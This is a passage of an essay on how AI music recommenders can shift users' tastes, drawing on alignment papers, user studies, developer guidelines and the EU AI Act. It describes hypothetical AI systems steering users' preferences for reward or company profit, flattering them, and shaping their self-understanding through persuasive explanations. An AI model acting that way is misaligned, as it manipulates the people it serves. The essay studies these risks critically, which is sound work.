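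The ability to change course can't be strictly necessary, though. Clara might ask the app to lock her dance tunes until March because she knows she will give up otherwise. She would have less control in January, but only because of a choice she made in October. A sensible app might agree to a lock of a week or two and make her renew it. Ammann presents self-direction as a starting point, not a complete account. The idea of self-direction is also little help with people like Hawkins's housewife, who may direct her own life by values that a careful upbringing gave her.

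### What would a good assistant do?

Most widely used AI systems are built on the assumption that following people's preferences also means following their values, according to a research brief from the Technical University of Munich's ethics institute, IEAI (2026). *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes instead aligning systems with standards that suit their role. Under this proposal, a general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant would do, which is often but not always what the user prefers at that moment.

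They argue that developers already work this way to some extent. The people who rate chatbots' answers during training usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or true, not whether they would enjoy it, so the ratings in effect train the model to follow a standard for the job.

A good assistant, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe it, doesn't assume that a person's preferences in one setting carry over to another. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It respects the values behind the person's requests and lets those values change through exploration, reflection or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them. It also takes other people's interests into account. On this view, the app may lead Clara towards opera because she asked, and should tell her if she seems to be losing interest in dancing.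 If she can't decide between a life with more opera and one with more dancing, the app shouldn't quietly decide for her.

This is close to how we judge human helpers, and it avoids choosing one version of Clara whose ratings count. But it relies on knowing which ways of changing someone are acceptable, which is the distinction Ammann is trying to draw. The role can also be unclear. A music teacher should play pupils more than what they already like, but a DJ shouldn't play arias to a dance floor. When Clara types her request, she is asking the app to switch from DJ to teacher. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society will have to agree on the standards for assistants, and perhaps it could agree that users should choose between these roles.

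A good standard won't help much if the system still gains by changing what people ask for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe this incentive with a formula:

U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

U is the system's total reward, s is the state of the world at each step, and c is the context, such as the user's current request. Suppose the app earns a reward of 9 for an evening when Clara asks for dance tunes and 5 when she asks for opera, because beginners are hard to please. Over 50 evenings, it would earn 450 from dance tunes or 250 from opera. The app therefore gains by persuading her to stop asking for opera, even if it does its best whenever she asks for it.

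Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building systems that don't compare totals across different sequences of requests. The app would still prefer a 6 to a 5 on an opera evening, but it wouldn't rank a year of dance requests above a year of opera requests, so it would gain nothing by steering Clara from one to the other. It could still teach her to enjoy opera if she asked it to. They draw on a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for AI systems that don't resist being shut down, and admit that it is unclear how to build such systems at scale.

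### A recommender with its own tastes

Some designers have tried to help people appreciate unfamiliar music instead of just playing it to them. In *Beyond Serendipity*, Moribe and Ushiama (2026) gave 14 people a chatbot "peer" with its own musical preferences. The person and the peer recommended songs to each other, explained why they liked them and built a shared playlist of songs they both approved. Each participant tried a peer with similar tastes, a peer with distant tastes and an ordinary assistant with no stated tastes.

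Participants felt that the similar peer expanded their interests more than the ordinary assistant did (average ratings of 5.21 and 4.43). They also found the activity more valuable with the similar peer (5.62 and 4.55). Some complained that the ordinary assistant accepted their suggestions without pushback. The distant peer scored only slightly above the ordinary assistant on average, but opinions of it varied. One person rated the distant peer 7, the similar peer 5 and the assistant 1, while others found the distant peer's suggestions tiring.

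With only 14 participants, the study's results are only suggestive. The result for expanded interests just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance on a test for a difference in one direction, but would not pass on a two-sided test. The result for value is stronger. The study also measured how people felt about the sessions, not whether they later came to love any of the songs. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that an agreeable assistant is the best guide to harder music. Moribe and Ushiama suggest letting users control how far the peer's tastes differ from theirs, so Clara could begin with a peer who likes both disco and Puccini.

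Clara's colleague, however, developed her love of opera independently, whereas a language model generates the simulated peer's tastes. A company could give every peer a taste for the songs that cost the company least. Users would know they were talking to a chatbot but not why it favored those songs. The company could reduce this worry by telling users how it chooses a peer's tastes, or by letting them write the peer's profile.

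### Explanations that help, and explanations that take over

Yun and Lim (2025), in *User Experience with LLM-powered Conversational Recommendation Systems*, gave users this kind of control. For three weeks, 12 people in their twenties designed and used their own music recommenders, which the researchers set up in ChatGPT. One participant loved Korean rock ballads and asked for Japanese songs like them. Another wanted to get away from familiar music, so she had the system choose songs for an invented character. Like the first participant, Clara could start from what she already enjoys and ask for arias that have something in common with her favourite dance tunes.

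Participants also asked the system to explain its choices. One said she could easily tell whether she liked a song but not why, and that hearing about its genre, period and style helped her work it out. Another found the explanations useful even when he disagreed with them, because he noticed he liked something else about the song.

The explanations helped people think about their tastes, but sometimes replaced that thinking. When the system gave a convincing analysis of why she had liked something, the participant who had found it hard to say why she liked a song found herself thinking that this must be her taste. Another participant worried that she would find it harder to judge a song objectively if the system presented it as chosen just for her.

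Kanwal and Tran's ban on increasing factual error might not rule this out. If the app tells Clara that she loves dramatic voices, she may start listening for them and come to love them. The statement would have been false when she read it but true a month later, partly because the app had told her so.

Yun and Lim suggest making some explanations ambiguous so that users have to interpret them. This may make some people reflect, but a vague description of someone's taste can also be harder to reject, as with a horoscope. It seems better to ask for the user's view first. The app could ask Clara what she noticed in the quartet before pointing out that the four singers want different things. She would then have her own opinion to compare with the explanation, much as she would when talking to her colleague in the interval.

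The study can't show whether either method would produce a lasting taste. Yun and Lim acknowledge that three weeks is too short to see people build new preferences from start to finish, or for the system's novelty to wear off.

### Do current rules cover slow changes of taste?

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), written to guide the training of Anthropic's Claude models, states that Claude should not encourage excessive engagement or reliance when this isn't in the person's interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said that they want to improve. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone we return to because they add something to our lives and not because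 we feel compelled to.

This standard is helpful in Clara's case. She has said she wants a better ear, so an assistant that simply chose her music forever would not be giving her what she asked for. The standard also seems broad enough to cover a slow change of taste that left her worse off, since Anthropic asks Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing. But it doesn't specify whether the person should reflect before or after the change. If a year with the assistant has altered what Clara wants, she may endorse a reliance she would have rejected at the start.

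A slow change is also harder to test for than a bad answer. Anthropic uses sycophancy as one measure of whether Claude serves people's long-term well-being. That measure could detect a chatbot that praises everything Clara likes, but not one that disagreed with her frankly in every conversation and still narrowed her tastes over a year.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* likewise states that the company's models should help users make their own best decisions, work to understand their goals, and avoid steering them with an agenda. This would allow a model to lead Clara towards opera, because the goal is hers, but would forbid a hidden plan to promote cheap songs. Training on approval can also produce steering that nobody planned, and it is unclear whether that counts as an agenda. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) also bars models from encouraging isolation or emotional reliance,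 but this addresses attachment to the chatbot rather than changes in someone's taste for music. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

The European Union's AI Act has legal force but covers much less of this ground. The 2021 draft, which Franklin and colleagues quote, would have banned systems that use subliminal techniques to distort a person's behaviour in ways that cause physical or psychological harm. The final Act, adopted in 2024, extends the ban to purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and it applies whether the distortion is the aim or only the effect. But the ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

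An app that exploited a gambler's weakness with false promises might meet all these conditions. One that slowly taught Clara to prefer cheaper songs almost certainly wouldn't, because it needn't deceive her and the result would be hard to call significant harm. A criminal-style ban should probably be this narrow, since a law against every commercial influence on taste would also apply to record shops. But this leaves slow changes mostly to the companies, which would first have to look for them. A music service could stop adjusting the playlists of a random group of consenting listeners for a year, then ask everyone what they now enjoy, what they used to enjoy, and whether they still can.
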